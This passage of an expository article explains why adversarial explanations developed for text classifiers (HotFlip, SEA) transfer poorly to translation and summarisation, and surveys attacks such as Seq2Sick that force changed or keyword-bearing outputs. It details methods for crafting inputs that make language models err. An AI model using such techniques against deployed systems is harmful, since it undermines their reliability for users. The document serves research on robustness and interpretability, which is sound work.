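# Why adversarial explanations do not transfer easily to sequence-to-sequence tasks

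## Adversarial examples as explanations of text classifiers

An adversarial explanation is a pair of texts that shows what a machine-learning model's output depends on. It consists of an ordinary input that the model handles correctly, such as a film review, and an adversarial example, which is a slightly altered version that makes the model err even though the right answer has not changed. If a program labels a review positive, but labels it negative when "best" is replaced with "finest", then the label depends on the choice of word as well as the reviewer's meaning. Researchers developed such explanations for text classifiers, which sort texts into a fixed set of classes. Models that write text, such as translators, summarisers and chat models, have no such set of classes, so it is much less clear what counts as a changed output, or when a changed output explains anything.

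### Labels and generated text

A text classifier computes a probability for each class, and the class with the highest probability is the predicted label. The gold label is the text's correct class, usually as judged by human annotators, and can differ from the predicted label. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) surveys methods for explaining language models after training, using examples from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film-review sentences labelled for sentiment. One of these, "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama", has the gold label "negative". The survey's hypothetical classifier gives "negative" a probability of only 0.18, so it wrongly predicts "positive".

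A sequence-to-sequence model takes a text and produces a text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives the next token a probability of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". The simplest rule for picking one, which *Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) calls greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token, here "all". Sampling instead draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "the" would come out in about a third of runs. Either way, the program appends the token to the text and computes new probabilities for the next position until the output is complete, so an early pick affects everything after it.

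The same language model can classify text or perform sequence-to-sequence tasks. Jurafsky and Martin use a language model to classify the sentiment of "I like Jackie Chan" by giving it an unfinished statement about the sentence's sentiment and comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. When the task is to translate or summarise the sentence, the output is a whole text, and several different texts may be equally right.

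### What makes the pair an explanation

Madsen and colleagues define an adversarial example as an input that causes a wrong prediction because of the model's limitations. Such an example, $\tilde{x}$, is usually made by altering an existing input $x$ that the model classifies correctly. For the pair to reflect the model truthfully, they require that the predicted label changes from $x$ to $\tilde{x}$ while the gold label stays the same. They also want the two texts to be similar, which in many applications means that one paraphrases the other.

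They list similarity as desirable rather than strictly necessary, but it matters a good deal in practice. A small edit directs the reader to a few words. It is also the usual evidence that the gold label still applies, because a search may try thousands of altered texts, too many to annotate by hand.

These conditions are useful because one can check them. Many explanation methods highlight the input words that mattered most for the prediction, but Madsen and colleagues find little consensus on how to measure whether the highlighting reflects the model. With an adversarial pair, one runs the classifier on both texts and compares the labels. One must then establish that the two texts mean the same thing.

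Madsen and colleagues class an adversarial example as a local explanation because it concerns one input and its prediction rather than the whole model. They also call it contrastive because it explains one case by comparing it with another. Highlighting "best" in a review shows a word that mattered to the prediction, while an adversarial example adds a second text that the model classified differently. Social scientists generally consider contrastive explanations easier for people to understand, so Madsen and colleagues expect adversarial examples to serve people well. They infer this from research on explanation in general and knew of no work that had tested it for adversarial examples. They guessed that researchers took the benefit for granted, but still asked for a test.

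Madsen and colleagues' definition also leaves out overstability, where a model treats two texts with different meanings as the same. In the lecture *Adversarial Examples in NLP*, Cavallo and Ragavan (2020) distinguish this from oversensitivity, where a model treats two texts with the same meaning as different. An adversarial explanation under the definition can reveal only oversensitivity, because an overstable classifier keeps its label when the label should change, so there is no label flip (change in the class ranked first) to show.

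### HotFlip

Finding $\tilde{x}$ by trying every single-word swap in an eight-token review, with a vocabulary of 20,000 words, would require running the classifier about 160,000 times. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2018) instead estimates the effects of all these swaps using one forward pass through the network and one backward pass to compute the gradient.

The estimate concerns the loss, a number that measures how badly the classifier does on an input whose right label is $y$. For classifiers it is commonly the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right label. A probability of 0.91 gives a loss of 0.09, and a probability of 0.08 gives a loss of 2.53. The gradient consists of the rates at which the loss would change if one nudged each number in the input. Those numbers come from a one-hot encoding: every word is a long list of zeros, one for each entry in the vocabulary,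 with a single 1 at the place of the word itself. To replace word $v$ with word $\tilde{v}$ at position $t$ is to turn one 1 into a 0 and one 0 into a 1. The estimated change in loss is then a difference between two entries of the gradient:

$$\mathcal{L}(y, \tilde{x}_{t:v \to \tilde{v}}) - \mathcal{L}(y, x) \approx \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(y, x)}{\partial x_{t,\tilde{v}}} - \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(y, x)}{\partial x_{t,v}}$$

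Computing the true change in loss on the left would take another run of the classifier, but the right side uses only two numbers that the program already has. HotFlip computes the right side for every position and every candidate word, which requires only subtractions, and makes the swap with the largest value. To make several swaps, it recomputes the gradient on the altered text and repeats the process, using beam search to keep a few of the most promising sequences of swaps at each stage.

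A gradient describes the effect of very small changes to the input, but swapping a word is a larger change, so the estimate can be wrong. One has to run the classifier on the altered text to check whether the label changed. Madsen and colleagues add that a search that builds its edits one at a time would miss combined effects such as a double negative, where neither word has much effect alone.

The formula also doesn't preserve the meaning of the text. In a positive review, the most damaging swap could well be "good" to "bad", and Ebrahimi and colleagues point out that a classifier should change its label after that swap. They therefore add constraints on word swaps. The two words must be the same part of speech, and their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent how each word is used) must have a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means that they point in exactly the same direction.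 The search may not replace stop-words (very common words such as "the") or swap a word for another form of the same word.

Madsen and colleagues illustrate the method with a sentence from the Treebank and hypothetical edits and probabilities. The review is "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy", its gold label is positive, and the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.91. HotFlip first changes "best" to "finest", which lowers the probability to 0.30, and then changes "unpredictable" to "unforeseeable", which lowers it to 0.08.

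With two classes, a probability of 0.30 for "positive" leaves 0.70 for "negative", so the first swap has already flipped the label and the pair meets the definition. A second swap still serves HotFlip's objective of increasing the loss, which rises from 0.09 to 1.20 after the first swap and to 2.53 after the second. But it makes the pair less useful as an explanation, because the reader has to weigh two changes instead of one, and "unforeseeable comedy" is not quite what an English speaker would write. The change from "best" to "finest" is enough to show that the positive label depended on a particular word of praise and that a near-synonym could not replace it. The pair does not show why. "Finest" might be rare in the training data, or it might happen to occur there in unfriendly reviews.

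When Ebrahimi and colleagues ran HotFlip with its constraints on a word-level sentiment classifier, they found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two word swaps, 2% of the test reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly. In a scathing review that called "enigma" a good name for such an obtuse movie, HotFlip changed "good" to "terrific". In another very negative review, it changed "nice" to "wonderful". Both swaps replaced a mildly positive word with a strongly positive one and flipped the label, which suggests that the classifier gave too much weight to the tone of single words relative to the sarcasm around them.

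Single-character edits succeeded far more often, though against a different classifier, which sorts news items by topic. Changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the predicted topic of an item about the Soweto township from World, with 57% confidence, to Science and Technology, with 95%. To check that such edits preserve the correct label, Ebrahimi and colleagues had crowd workers label clean and altered items. Median accuracy was 87.49% on the clean items and 85.71% on the altered ones. This is direct evidence that character edits preserve the correct label, but for word swaps they relied on the constraints to ensure this.

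### Semantically Equivalent Adversaries

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, generate paraphrases of the input and look for one that changes the classifier's prediction. Their method, Semantically Equivalent Adversaries (SEA), needs only the classifier's predictions, without gradients or other access to its internals.

The paraphrases come from translation. A paraphrasing model translates the sentence into other languages (Portuguese and French in their experiments) and back into English, and assigns each candidate $\tilde{x}$ a probability $q(\tilde{x} \mid x)$. From this SEA computes a score for how well the candidate preserves the meaning:

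$$S(x, \tilde{x}) = \min\left(1, \frac{q(\tilde{x} \mid x)}{q(x \mid x)}\right)$$

The denominator is the probability that the paraphrasing model returns the sentence unchanged. It makes the scores of different sentences comparable. Suppose one sentence has ten equally good renderings, including itself, and another has two. The model would give each rendering a probability of 0.1 for the first sentence and 0.5 for the second. Dividing by the probability of the unchanged sentence gives a score of 1 in both cases. The ratio also corrects for longer sentences being inherently less likely, which is the reason Madsen and colleagues give for using it.

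SEA then runs the classifier on the candidates, discards those that don't change the label, and keeps the one with the highest score. In the version Madsen and colleagues give, the score must also be at least 0.8. In their invented example, which uses the same review as before, the paraphrase "the best and most unpredictable comedy this year" changes hardly any words and scores 0.87, but it lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.91 to 0.13.

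SEA searches for the text most similar to the original that still flips the label, whereas HotFlip searches for the most damaging change within a similarity limit. SEA's objective is closer to what an explanation needs.

The 0.8 threshold is somewhat doubtful. Ribeiro and colleagues used 0.0008, the cut-off that best separated crowd workers' judgments of which candidates were equivalent to the original. A paraphrase could therefore pass even if the paraphrasing model gave it a probability 1,250 times lower than that of an exact copy. Thresholds for other measures also vary, and each is meaningful only for the measure on which it was calibrated. *HotFlip* used 0.8 for the cosine similarity of words, whereas *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) chose 0.9 after asking people whether swapping one word for another would change a sentence's meaning. For whole passages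 compared with a sentence encoder, the same paper found that judges on average accepted the altered text at 0.98. *Say It Another Way* (2025) fitted its thresholds to human annotations and chose 0.75 for SBERT, a model that turns sentences into vectors. Changing the threshold made little difference on two other similarity measures.

The calibration depends on human judgement. In a reading-group post with the same title as the SEA paper, Nie (2019) observes that linguists have no precise and objective definition of meaning, and that "equivalent" here means what crowd workers judged equivalent. This is probably good enough for film reviews, because the gold label has only two values and a paraphrase can change the meaning somewhat before a positive review stops being positive.

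The edits that SEA found to flip real classifiers' predictions are often very small. Ribeiro and colleagues generalised individual adversaries into replacement rules and tested them on a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews. Replacing "movie" with "film" turned 2% of its correct predictions into mistakes. For example, a sentence saying that the movie "pretty much sucked" went from negative to positive. The reverse replacement made another 1% wrong, including "Excellent film". These percentages may understate the problem. Nie notes that a similar rule, "color" to "colour", can only affect inputs containing the word, so the rate among those inputs could be very high even if the overall rate is low. Changing only the word order can also flip a prediction. Cavallo and Ragavan show a favourable review that begins "Doesn't get any more meaty and muscular" and ends with "this American drama".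 Moving "American drama" to the front changes its label from positive to negative.

How often such a pair is found depends partly on who checks it. In a study on film reviews, Ribeiro and colleagues had at least ten workers rate how close in meaning each adversary was to its original. The top-scoring SEA passed in 26% of 300 comparisons, about as often as the best attempt of a person who had ten tries at fooling the classifier (25%). The rate rose to 33% when people chose among the five highest-scoring candidates, because the scorer often ranked a good paraphrase in the top five but not first. Ribeiro and colleagues compared the 33% with roughly 1.6% for HotFlip's word swaps. The gap is large, but the two figures come from different classifiers and different reviews, and the higher one includes human selection.

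These experiments involve people, but they don't answer the question that Madsen and colleagues raised. Ribeiro and colleagues measured whether people could find adversaries and faulty rules, and whether retraining would remove the faults. Retraining removed most of them on the sentiment task, where errors on a test set built from the rules fell from 12.6% to 3.4%. This is good evidence that SEA helps with debugging. A test of explanation would instead show people some adversarial pairs and then ask them to predict how the classifier will label a new review.

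The usefulness of an adversarial explanation also depends on which label flip the search returns. Madsen and colleagues say that these methods offer no control over the direction of the search. Changing "unpredictable" to "unforeseeable" may cause the largest error, but a user might care much more that changing "women's chess club" to "men's chess club" flips the label.

### Adversarial and counterfactual explanations

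A counterfactual explanation shows how the input would have to change for the output to be different. Under this broad definition, any small input change that changes the output counts, whether or not the right answer changes too, so an adversarial explanation is one kind of counterfactual explanation. Madsen and colleagues define the terms more narrowly, saying that an adversarial example must keep the gold label of the original, while a counterfactual example should have a different one, often the opposite. They complain that some works confuse the terms, which is easy to do because both kinds of edit should be small and both flip the predicted label.

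Their comedy review shows the difference. One edit below preserves its meaning and the other reverses it. The probabilities are again invented.

| Text | Right answer | Probability of "positive" | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| the year's best and most unpredictable comedy | positive | 0.91 | positive |
| the year's finest and most unforeseeable comedy | positive | 0.08 | negative |
| the year's worst and most predictable comedy | negative | 0.04 | negative |

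One needs to know the correct labels to tell the two edits apart, since the classifier's scores of 0.08 and 0.04 both mean a confident "negative". The classifier mislabels the "finest" version, so that pair exposes a dependence on wording that it should not have. Its label for the "worst" version is correct, and a faultless classifier would produce the same pair, which shows which words determine the label.

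Adversarial and counterfactual explanations both suit the way people ask for reasons. A "why" question usually has the form "why this rather than that?", where "that" is an alternative outcome called the foil. For a classifier with two labels, the foil is the other label. Because both kinds of explanation depend on these labels, Madsen and colleagues restrict counterfactual explanations to classifiers and say that adversarial explanations do not generalise easily to sequence-to-sequence problems.

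## What a label flip requires and what generated text lacks

Madsen and colleagues write that adversarial explanations "do not generalize easily" to sequence-to-sequence problems because these explanations are "framed by the output class". They add that one could imagine attaching an offensive-text classifier to the output, but they offer no further argument. The word "easily" leaves open how hard the transfer is and whether it is equally hard for every task.

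The definition requires the predicted label to change while the gold label stays the same. Checking this takes a rule for which outputs count as the same answer. Classification comes with such a rule because its outputs are labels, and two labels are either identical or not. Translation produces text and has no built-in rule of this kind. Anyone can see that two translations differ, but somebody has to add a rule to determine whether they differ in a respect worth explaining, and different rules will select different pairs as explanations.

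Later researchers encountered the same problem. In *CELL your Model*, which explains the responses of large language models, Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024) observe that "there is no class prediction to explain". Methods for finding counterfactual explanations generally assume a one-dimensional, very often discrete, output, as Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, and a generated document is neither.

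### What a set of labels provides

Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, write the conditions compactly. With $f(x)$ for the label that a classifier predicts for $x$, an altered input $x'$ is an adversarial example aimed at a wrong class $y'$ if

$$f(x') = y' \quad \text{and} \quad d(x, x') < \gamma$$

Here $d$ is a distance that is small when two inputs are in some sense equivalent, and $\gamma$ is the largest distance allowed. The user has to choose both, which takes considerable judgement, as the widely varying similarity thresholds for word swaps and paraphrases show. Comparing the outputs only requires checking whether the two labels are equal. The label set already provides a short list of mutually exclusive classes that covers every case, with one right answer and an alternative to compare it with.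 The classifier also normally gives the same prediction each time it runs on the same input.

Generated text has no short list. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the number of possible outputs of 20 tokens, which is about one sentence, is

$$32{,}000^{20} \approx 10^{90}$$

Nearly all of these are gibberish that no decent model would produce, so the figure overstates the difficulty. The number of correct outputs is a better measure, and it is also very large. For *HyTER* (Dreyer and Marcu, 2012), annotators built networks of interchangeable English phrases for Arabic and Chinese sentences averaging 24 words. In one example, three ways of saying "the approval rate" and three ways of saying "close to" give nine ways of saying that the approval rate is close to zero. Each further choice in a sentence multiplies the number of translations. For the Arabic sentences, the median network contained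 1.5 million translations when one annotator built it and 21 billion when Dreyer and Marcu merged all the annotators' work.

A few of these combinations are ungrammatical, and the networks also miss good translations. Matching an independent human translation to the nearest one in the network required edits amounting to 19% of its length for Arabic and 34% for Chinese. About half of those edits were minor, such as adding or removing an optional "the" or replacing "this" with "that". So even when a list of correct translations has billions of entries, an output that isn't on it may still be correct.

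The right answer can also change when the input does. If "best" becomes "finest" in a positive review, the gold label is still positive, but a good German translation might well change a word too. Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2018) make the related point in *Adversarial Gain* that the ideal output for an altered input is sometimes unavailable or ambiguous. For translation, the requirement that the right answer stay the same is therefore hard even to state, let alone check.

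Generated text also has no default foil, whereas with two labels the foil is the other label. The question "why this translation?" has billions of possible foils, and different foils lead to different explanations. *Unveiling and Manipulating Prompt Influence in Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a language model completing "Amanda was respected by some". The word "some" explains why the model would write "waitresses" rather than "waitress", while "respected" is the main reason it would write "waitress" rather than "pictures".

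Repeatability is the easiest of these to recover. When a model samples its tokens, the output can change with no edit at all, as Goethals and colleagues warn, but greedy decoding removes that variation. However, it doesn't restore the ranking that a label flip refers to. In the earlier example of "So long and thanks for", the next token was "all" with a probability of 0.44 and "the" with 0.33. Suppose the most probable way to finish the text has a probability of 0.3 after "all" and 0.9 after "the". The complete text with "the" then has a probability of about 0.30 and the one with "all" about 0.13, but greedy decoding takes "all" because it is the more probable next token.

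Even if one could find the most probable text, its probability would be low. With two classes, the top class always has a probability of at least one half, but a 20-token output would have a probability of only about 0.01 even if every token had a probability of 0.8. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, measured how thinly translation models spread their probability. They trained models to translate German, Sinhala and Nepali to and from English, then sampled 1,000 translations of each test sentence. On sentences held out from the training data, the distinct translations sampled for each sentence together covered an average of 16.4% to 57.8% of the probability, depending on the language pair. They covered much less on text from outside the training domain.

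Eikema and Aziz conclude that the most likely translation has so little probability that it can be considered "essentially arbitrary". They also cite earlier work in which the most likely translation was often the empty string. A tiny shift in probabilities can therefore make a different text the most likely one while the model's overall behaviour hardly changes. A classifier can also flip on a tiny shift, from 0.51 to 0.49, but its probabilities then show that two known options were nearly tied.

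### A label flip relative to a partition

Suppose a model translates the German sentence "Der Arzt hat gestern zwei Patienten entlassen" as "The doctor discharged two patients yesterday". Suppose also that four slightly altered versions of the German, all with the same meaning, produce the four English outputs in this table. Each column divides the possible outputs into classes in a different way.

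| New output | By exact wording | By meaning | By whether patients left hospital | By number of patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The physician discharged two patients yesterday | flip | no flip | no flip | no flip |
| Yesterday the doctor discharged two patients | flip | no flip | no flip | no flip |
| The doctor discharged three patients yesterday | flip | flip | no flip | flip |
| The doctor admitted two patients yesterday | flip | flip | flip | no flip |

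If every distinct string is its own class, all four edits flip the label. So would almost any other edit to the wording, and a search for the smallest one would tend to return something trivial. Putting several strings into one class avoids this, but a single class containing every text would never allow a flip, so someone has to decide which strings belong together. The last two columns show how that decision changes which edits count as flips. A user who groups texts by whether patients left hospital will find the edit that turned "discharged" into "admitted" but miss the wrong number, and a user who groups them by number will do the reverse. Grouping by meaning catches both mistakes, but it requires a judge of whether two texts mean the same thing. That can be unclear even for "doctor" and "physician", because "physician" is slightly more formal.

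Such a division of all possible outputs into classes, with every output in exactly one, is an output partition. Write $c(y)$ for the class of an output $y$. For a model $f$ that gives one output per input, an edit from $x$ to $\tilde{x}$ flips the label relative to the partition if

$$c(f(x)) \neq c(f(\tilde{x}))$$

An ordinary classifier already outputs classes, so $c$ leaves them unchanged. For a text generator, someone must specify $c$ before the expression has a definite meaning.

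A flip under this definition is enough for a counterfactual explanation, but an adversarial explanation also requires the new output to be wrong. If the original output is acceptable and every acceptable output for both inputs lies in the same class, any flip is a mistake. If acceptable outputs lie in several classes, a flip may be harmless. For example, if translations are sorted by whether they contain "physician", the first row of the table shows a flip. A hospital with a house style might want to know what in the German caused it, but the model has made no translation error.

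Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, reach much the same construction starting from a different problem. They want to infer what a language model would have done in a different situation, and they group its possible actions by meaning, such as cautious or courageous. They call the grouping a "(soft) partition" because an action may belong to a group only with some probability. A partition with too few groups leaves out important differences, and one with too many is hard to interpret. Finding the balance takes expert judgement when a person defines the groups. A second language model can discover the groups instead, but the balance then depends on the choice of discovery method.

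A classifier's labels are also somebody's choice. With a scale of one to five stars instead of two sentiment labels, a change from four stars to five would count as a flip. But the people who define a classification task choose the labels before training. Annotators use those labels, the model learns to distinguish between them, and users see its answers in those terms. With a translator, the person seeking an explanation usually divides the possible outputs into classes after training, and the model may never have learned to separate its outputs that way.

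### From short answers to stories

Some text-generation tasks have a usable partition, and the easiest cases are those in which a language model writes a label. Several recent studies of whether language models can explain themselves use only such tasks. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) considers tasks with two possible outputs and tests whether a model's proposed edit flips its own prediction when the model sees the edited text in a fresh context. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) has a model label a text, edit it minimally so that the label would flip, and then label the result. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) calculates a label flip rate, the share of altered questions for which the model's answer differs from its answer to the original. These models can write anything, but the label flip is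 well defined because the tasks allow few answers, so the difficulty lies more in the task than in the kind of model.

Defining a label flip takes slightly more work for short factual answers. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduces SimpleQA, a set of questions each designed to have "a single, indisputable answer". Responses are graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and the grading instructions specify which wordings get the same grade. One example in the revised instructions used by *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is about the names of Barack Obama's children. The answer "sasha and malia obama" is correct despite its lower-case letters. "Malia" alone is incorrect, as is "Malia, Sasha, and Susan", and "I don't know" is not attempted. With these grades, one can look for a rephrased question that turns a correct answer into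 an incorrect one, exactly as with a film review.

The partition is a choice even here. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) includes graders that judge factual answers as correct or incorrect, on five levels from 0 to 1, or by a continuous score. "Malia" would presumably get partial credit under a rubric that allows it. Changing the answer from both names to one would then lower the grade by a level or two, and with a continuous score the change would be a flip only if someone had set a threshold. But people would rarely disagree about which answer is better, so the choice does little harm.

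Computer code is longer and much freer in form, but unit tests can check it automatically. A unit test runs a program on a given input and compares the result with the expected one, so two programs that share hardly a line can both pass and fall into the same class. What counts as a correct answer also stays the same when an edit to the request doesn't change the required behaviour. *ReCode* (2022) makes such edits to prompts for code, including common typos in the description, four spaces in place of a tab, and a different style of function name. *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (2025) changes as little as one character in a function name and measures how often the new code passes its tests.

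These studies measure robustness over many prompts and don't try to explain single outputs. *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025), for example, describes a measure called robust pass@k. Ordinary pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ generated programs passes the tests, and the robust version takes the worst case over several randomly altered prompts. Still, whenever the code for the original prompt passes and the code for an equivalent prompt fails, the two prompts form an adversarial pair. Passing only approximates correctness, because the tests may miss some faults, but the programmer has usually accepted that approximation before asking for an explanation.

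Translation has no such test, but it does have a fairly clear aim, which is to preserve the meaning of the source. In *What Comes Next?*, Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues (2023) measured how much people's outputs differ when they do the same task. For translation they used 500 English sentences, each with ten additional German versions by ten translators. They compared pairs of versions by shared words, grammatical patterns and the distance between sentence embeddings, a rough measure of difference in meaning. Human translations varied little on all three. This supports a partition by meaning, in which nearly all good translations fall into one class. But there is no quick way to decide whether a translation belongs to that class. Dreyer and Marcu's annotators needed two hours or more per sentence to write down one such class, and they still missed some translations.

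Dividing outputs by meaning does not work for summaries, because two good summaries of a long article can leave out different things. One might report a company's loss and the other its new chief executive. Their meanings differ, but both may be acceptable, so a change from one to the other could be a flip without a mistake. Dividing by factual accuracy would put both in the same class, but it would ignore the change of topic, which may be what the reader wants explained. Giulianelli and colleagues did not measure summarisation, so its place between translation and stories rests on this argument.

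For stories, they had 759 prompts from a Reddit forum, each with at least five human stories. The grammar varied about as little as in translation, but the words and meanings varied almost as much as in open-ended conversation, the most variable task they studied. They suspect that this understates how much stories vary, because writers on the forum can read one another's contributions. For most story prompts, any decent story is a right answer. We can divide stories by whether they end happily and look for a small edit to the prompt that changes the ending. But if the prompt didn't ask for either ending, neither is wrong, so the result is a counterfactual explanation of the ending rather than an adversarial one.

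### Treating each token as a label

A language model is a classifier in one sense, since each step of greedy decoding picks the top-ranked token from a fixed vocabulary. The tokens are mutually exclusive and exhaustive classes, and HotFlip could use its gradient to search for a word substitution in the prompt that changes which token is picked. If a 20-token output were simply 20 classifications in a row, adversarial explanations would transfer without difficulty.

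If two prompts lead to the same text up to some point, their next tokens can be compared like two labels. But once the texts diverge, each later token follows a different beginning, and the positions no longer correspond. "The doctor discharged two patients yesterday" and "Yesterday the doctor discharged two patients" mean the same thing but differ at all six word positions. The fourth word, for example, is "two" in the first sentence and "discharged" in the second. Replacing "two" with "three" changes only one position, and so does replacing "doctor" with "physician". A count of token flips would therefore treat the harmless reordering as the largest change and couldn't distinguish a factual error from a synonym.

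The opposite failure occurs when the tokens stay the same but the meaning changes. Pona and colleagues imagine a text adventure in which the player chooses between numbered actions. Option 2 is to hide when a bear appears in the woods, but to face the lion when one approaches in the jungle. If a model outputs "2" both times, the action changes from cautious to brave without a token flip. A partition by meaning therefore sometimes has to take into account the input as well as the output.

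Someone also has to decide which step to explain. Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability*, leave people to choose which next tokens are worth explaining, and note that function words such as determiners often aren't. Methods that contrast two candidate tokens at a fixed point can be informative about that point, as with Amanda and the waitresses. Explaining a whole translation this way would require knowing which of its words contains the difference of interest, which again depends on a view about which differences matter.

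### Successful attacks that explain little

Successful attacks on text generators do not by themselves show that adversarial explanations transfer, because an attack succeeds when it produces the change its designers specified. Henderson and colleagues found that what counts as a mistake in generated text varies from paper to paper. They discuss an example from Seq2Sick, an attack on translation and summarisation models. The attack aimed to make an English-to-German translator output the words "Hund sitzt" ("dog sits") for the sentence "A toddler is cooking with another person". It replaced "toddler" with "dog" and "cooking" with "sit", and the German translation accordingly mentioned a sitting dog.

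The attack achieved its aim, but Henderson and colleagues point out that the new output is a correct translation of the new input. The right answer changed along with the prediction, so the pair is at most a counterfactual explanation, not an adversarial one. As a counterfactual, it shows that the German mentions a dog because the English does.

In another of their examples, the edit to the input is small, and the problem is in the output. A news item began "leading season scorers in the bundesliga after saturday's third-round games". Changing "games" to "periods" changed the summary from "games standings" to "Scorers after third-round period". The two summaries share no words, which is what the attack required to succeed. Henderson and colleagues observe that the summariser may still be right. If anything, the new summary is better, since the item is about scorers and the original summary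 doesn't mention them.

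## How attacks on translation and summarisation define a changed output

An attack on a text generator needs a contrastive criterion, a rule for deciding when two outputs differ in the respect that matters. Researchers attacking translation and summarisation systems have mainly used four. The weakest accepts any difference between the outputs. The others require that no word stay in its original position, that a chosen keyword appear, or that the output lose its original meaning while the input keeps its own.

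An output can meet a stronger criterion without meeting all the weaker ones. The table below applies all four criteria to the earlier example, in which a model translated a German sentence as "The doctor discharged two patients yesterday" and then translated four altered versions of the German sentence that kept its meaning. The chosen keyword is "admitted".

| New output | Any difference | No word in its old position | Keyword "admitted" | Lost meaning |
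|---|---|---|---|---|
| The physician discharged two patients yesterday | yes | no | no | no |
| Yesterday the doctor discharged two patients | yes | yes | no | no |
| The doctor discharged three patients yesterday | yes | no | no | yes |
| The doctor admitted two patients yesterday | yes | no | yes | yes |

The rule about word positions accepts only the harmless reordering and rejects both mistranslations.

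### Any difference

In *Seq2Sick*, Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018) attacked summarisers and an English-to-German translator. They considered it trivial to count any difference in the output as a success, so they left out that criterion. Their method could easily meet it every time, and the only output word to change might be "the" or "a". They give HotFlip's success rate after one word change as 98.8% for translation and 76.24% for summarisation. The lower rate for summarisation is unsurprising, because a summary omits much of its source and an edit to an omitted detail may not change the summary.

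Success under this criterion shows only that the output depends on the edited word. A good translator's output should depend on nearly every word, so a success rate near 100% can't distinguish good translators from bad ones.

Some attacks still count any change in output as a success when a large language model writes the label. In *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) attacked GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as classifiers of emotion and sentiment, and defined success as any difference between the labels before and after the attack. They note that such a model may answer "Happy" when the permitted labels include "Joy" but not "Happy", yet a change from "Joy" to "Happy" would count as a success under their definition. Their average success rates with one query per text were 45.53% for emotions and 41.41% for film reviews, and these could include some changes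 of wording that kept the same meaning.

### No word in its old position

Cheng and colleagues' "non-overlapping" attack succeeds only if every position in the output holds a different word from before. Write $s_t$ for the word at position $t$ of the original output, which has $M$ words, and $z_t^{(y)}$ for the model's score for word $y$ at that position once it has read the altered input. A higher score means a higher probability. The attack looks for an input that makes this loss small:

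$$L_{\text{non-overlapping}} = \sum_{t=1}^{M} \max\left\{-\epsilon,\; z_t^{(s_t)} - \max_{y \neq s_t} z_t^{(y)}\right\}$$

The difference inside the braces is the original word's score minus the highest score of any other word. If these scores are 5.0 and 3.5, the difference is 1.5. It becomes negative once another word scores higher than the original. The floor $-\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is zero or a positive margin, limits how much a large negative difference at one position can offset a failure to change the word at another.

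HotFlip swaps words one at a time, whereas Seq2Sick adjusts the embeddings of all the input words together. After each step it moves every embedding to that of a nearby real word, and a penalty on the size of the changes keeps most words unchanged. Returning to real words at every step is essential, because when Cheng and colleagues searched freely and looked up the nearest words only at the end, a keyword attack failed on all 100 sentences they tried. To preserve meaning, Seq2Sick relies on changing few words and choosing replacements with similar embeddings. It does not check the meaning of the whole sentence, and Cheng and colleagues concede that similar embeddings do not guarantee similar meanings.

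They tested recurrent neural networks, an older design than the transformers behind today's chat models. The table gives their results for translations and for summaries of news sentences from the Gigaword collection, including results for the keyword attacks described below.

| Required change in the output | Summaries: success rate | Summaries: input words changed | Translations: success rate | Translations: input words changed |
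|---|---|---|---|---|
| No word in its old position | 86.0% | 2.17 | 89.4% | 3.5 |
| One keyword | 99.8% | 2.04 | 100.0% | 1.8 |
| Two keywords | 96.5% | 4.96 | 91.0% | 4.0 |
| Three keywords | 43.0% | 8.86 | 69.6% | 5.3 |

The Gigaword inputs averaged 30.1 words, so changing about two words is a small edit. The translation sentences averaged only 11.5 words, so changing 3.5 words alters almost a third of the sentence.

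One news sentence reports that President Milosevic, under threat from NATO over Kosovo, has ordered most units of his army back to barracks and "may well avoid an attack by the alliance". The model summarised it as "milosevic orders army back to barracks". When Seq2Sick replaced "ordered" with "jean-sebastien", the summary became "nato may not attack kosovo". The two summaries share no words, but the second is a fair account of another clause in the same sentence. That clause may now be the better one to summarise, because the edit removed the verb describing what Milosevic had done. The change shows that the first summary depended on "ordered", so the pair is a reasonable counterfactual explanation, but it doesn't show that the model made a mistake.

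Another example is better evidence of a fault. In the original sentence, flooding on the Yangtze remained serious although water levels had fallen on parts of the river. Seq2Sick replaced "on" with "that" and "remains" with "becomes", which changed the summary from "floods on yangtze river continue" to "flooding in water recedes in river". The altered sentence is ungrammatical, but it still means that the flooding is serious, while the new summary means the opposite. The word "river" is fourth in the first summary and sixth in the second. The attack permits this repetition because it compares the outputs position by position.

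A high success rate therefore includes both changes of topic and mistakes. It may also overstate the edit's effect, because one early change in the output can displace every later word.

### A required keyword

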